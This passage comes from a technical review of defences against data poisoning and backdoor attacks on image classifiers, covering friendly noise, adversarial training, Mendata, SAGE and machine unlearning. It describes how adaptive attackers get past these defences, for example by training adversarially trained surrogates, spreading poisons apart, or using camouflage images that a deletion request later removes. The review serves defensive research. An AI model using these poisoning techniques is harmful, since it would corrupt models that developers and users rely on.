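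The optimized friendly noise may contribute little. In the ablation, uniform random noise between −32 and 32 also stopped all 20 attacks on its own, with 91.61% accuracy, slightly higher than the combination's. Two other kinds of random noise lowered accuracy by about four points when used alone, so the distribution of the noise matters. With friendly noise alone, 10% of attacks still succeeded.

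Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker by changing Sleeper Agent to simulate the random noise while optimizing the poisons, as it does with crops and flips. Its success rate against the defence rose from 21.5% to 31.1%, or to 30.5% when it simulated both kinds of noise. These rates have reported errors of 8 to 9 points, so the increase may be chance. The defence kept most of its effect against the adapted attacks, but the test doesn't justify the claim that adaptive attacks cannot succeed. They also argue that an attacker would have to consider $2^p$ noise patterns for an image with $p$ pixel values, but an attacker can optimize for an average over random samples without trying every pattern.

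The defence lowered accuracy much more for victims who trained only the last layer on frozen features. It reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 35%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

### Adversarial training and an attack designed for it

Adversarial training prepares a model for perturbed inputs. At each step, the program looks for the small change to every training image that most increases its loss, then trains on the changed images:

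$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_0}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+v,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Adversarial training can also disrupt poisons, because the victim never trains on a poison exactly as the attacker made it. Zhang, Song and colleagues (*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, 2023) tested Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 victims adversarially trained with $\varepsilon_0 = 2$. The attack never succeeded with $\varepsilon = 16$ and a 4% budget.

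They then gave the attacker a surrogate that had also undergone adversarial training. Ideally, the attacker would match the gradient of each poison after the victim's change, but that requires solving another optimization problem inside every update. Zhang and colleagues instead match the unchanged poison's gradient and add a small reward for raising its loss, since a poison whose loss is already high should leave the victim less room to change it. The success rate rose from 0% to 62.5%.

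A defence that looked complete against an unprepared attacker therefore failed most of the time once the attacker changed the surrogate. The attacker needed a large budget of 4% of CIFAR-10, which is 40% of the adversarial class. On TinyImageNet the new attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, but its 0.5% budget equals all 500 images in a class. The poisons also transferred poorly to VGG-11 victims, where they never changed the prediction for the unaltered target image in ten runs on each dataset.

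The attacker has to guess whether the victim uses adversarial training. Against ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the new poisons succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for Witches' Brew. Training length can also matter. For one target with a 1% budget, the same poisons succeeded in none of eight runs after 40 epochs, five after 60 and all eight after 80. In the longer runs the model had begun to overfit, and its accuracy on perturbed test images was falling.

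Liu and colleagues found adversarial training much less effective, even against an attacker who did not adapt. It reduced the success rate of gradient matching only from 75% to 60% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Differences in the two groups' training settings probably explain some of the gap between their results.

Another defence, adversarial poisoning, creates poisons as the model trains and adds them to the victim's training batches so that the model learns to resist them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it reduced the attack's success rate to 15% with 93.27% accuracy at its mildest setting, and to 0% with 91.29% accuracy at its strictest. Training took 2.7 to 4.5 hours.

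### Altering images to resemble clean ones

A filter discards useful data along with the poisons. In *Mendata*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023; a different Huang from MetaPoison's first author) try to keep the suspicious images and make them harmless. The defender needs a mostly clean reference set. The other images are then changed until their features have a distribution similar to that of the reference set.

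Mendata measures similarity by the Wasserstein distance, the least total distance that the points of one distribution have to move to form the other. It estimates this distance with a small network trained to score untrusted images high and reference images low. The defender then changes the 5% of untrusted images with the highest scores so that their scores fall, and repeats both steps for up to 30 rounds. Finally, the defender doubles all the changes.

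With a perfectly clean reference set of about 5,000 images, the method reduced successful targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 17 in 20 to none, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point to 91.44%. It reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent from 89% to 3%, with a similar loss of accuracy.

Results were worse when a real detector chose the reference set. When the detector selected 3,000 images per class, no targeted attack succeeded and the backdoor worked 5% of the time, but accuracy was below 90%. Plain random noise, tuned to give similar accuracy, also stopped every targeted attack, but the backdoor still worked 31% of the time. Huang and colleagues used the original gradient-matching attacks in these tests, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who tries to make poisons resemble clean images in the feature extractor that Mendata uses.

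The method also works against people who mark their data to protect it. Huang and colleagues tested it on Radioactive Data, which marks images so that their owner can later show that a model was trained on them. On CIFAR-100, the owner detected the use of the data in all 20 tests without purification but in only four after it, even though 8% of the reference images carried marks. Marks planted by gradient matching, such as data taggants, might also be vulnerable, but the experiment did not include them.

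### Filtering data for a pretrained network

De Gaspari and colleagues filter images with a pretrained feature extractor that the defender already trusts. Their filter records the mean and variance of every channel at each batch normalization layer, whereas most filters check only the final features. It averages these values for each class and discards any image that is closer to another class's average than to that of its own class.

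The new filter looks for poisons that have moved towards the target's class, so they don't have to be rare or unusual within their own class. In the main tests, the budget was 14% of a 500-image dataset. That is 70 poisons, more than the 50 clean images in each class. With that many poisons, the clean images can look like the outliers. With spectral signatures as the defence, gradient matching still succeeded 66% of the time and accuracy fell to 65%. With the new filter, it succeeded 4% of the time and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. These averages cover four architectures and include only attacks that succeed without a defence.

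All the attacks in these tests tried to make the classifier label a frog as a ship. The filter also needs a trustworthy feature extractor, so it can't protect a victim who trains from scratch. The attacker has a copy of that extractor and could add a penalty that discourages a poison's layer statistics from moving towards those of the target's class. De Gaspari and colleagues argue that a poison must move that way to work, but their main experiments used existing attacks without this penalty.

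### SAGE and verified poisons

The most recent of these defences, published in 2026, starts from images that an expert has already checked. *SAGE* uses 22 of them on CIFAR-10: two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, compares every other training image with these 22. The score for a candidate is

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}},$$

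where $s_j$ is the candidate's cosine similarity to verified image $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The defender discards the candidate if the score is at least 0.5. If a candidate is equally similar to all the clean images and equally similar to both poisons, its similarity to the poisons must be greater by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. That is about 0.18 for $\tau = 13$.

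Checking all of CIFAR-10 takes four minutes because the extractor needs no retraining. Against gradient matching with $\varepsilon = 16$, the defence caught 480 poisons but also discarded about 417 clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 5%, and accuracy fell from 94.86% to 89.86%.

The filter is unlikely to have caused that five-point loss, since it removed less than 1% of the clean data. The results for Deep k-NN, a filter that compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, add to this doubt. In the same test, it removed only 39 poisons and fewer than 200 clean images, yet accuracy also fell to 90% and the attack's success rate fell to 10%. Liu and colleagues tested Deep k-NN at the same $\varepsilon$ and found that it left the success rate unchanged at 75%.

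A likely explanation is that the defended victim models were trained differently from the undefended ones. Shorter training, for example, lowers both accuracy and attack success. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, undefended models had 92.48% accuracy and a 25% attack success rate after 40 epochs, compared with 94.95% and 45% after 200. The number of poisons that *SAGE* removes is therefore better evidence for the method than the attack success rates.

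Backdoors with a shared trigger were harder to stop. With 500 poisons, the success rate of Narcissus fell from 91% to 13%, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. For the three triggers from *Wicked Oddities*, success fell from about 90% or more to between 27% and 46%, and accuracy fell by at most half a point. Another recent filter, FLARE, reduced their success to between 7% and 10%, but left the models with only 46% to 55% accuracy.

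Finding two confirmed poisons could require inspecting far more than 22 images. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. If 1% of the images are poisons and inspectors recognize 14% of the poisons they see, they would have to check about 1,400 images to find two. A forensic expert or an earlier security incident might supply them sooner. The defence also depends on correct verification, and the experiments did not test what happens when a poison gets into the clean reference set.

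They also didn't test an adaptive attacker. The attacker won't know which images the expert will verify, but could make the poisons less alike so that two examples reveal less about the rest. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests that such poisons might also be less effective. That isn't certain, because the calculation for EPIc shows that poisons with little in common can still add up to a gradient close to the target's.

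### Deleting data after training

A defender who discovers the poisons only after training can try machine unlearning, which aims to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model. The exact method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Faster methods adjust the existing parameters instead.

An attacker can use a data deletion request to activate poisons. *Hidden Poison* (Di et al., 2022) adds a second group of altered images, called camouflages, which counteract the poisons. The poisons use gradient matching as in Witches' Brew, while the camouflages imitate the target's gradient with its correct label. In two-class logistic regression, the target's gradients for the two labels point in exactly opposite directions. A model trained on both groups classifies the target correctly, so testing reveals nothing wrong. The attacker later asks for the camouflages to be deleted,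 perhaps under a privacy law, and the poisons take effect once the victim retrains without them. Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because it completely removes the camouflages' influence on the model.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods that are faster than full retraining on poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisons, even with a fairly large compute budget and when the defender specified which examples to forget. A defender who has identified the poisons therefore can't assume that a faster method has worked, and may have to retrain the model fully.
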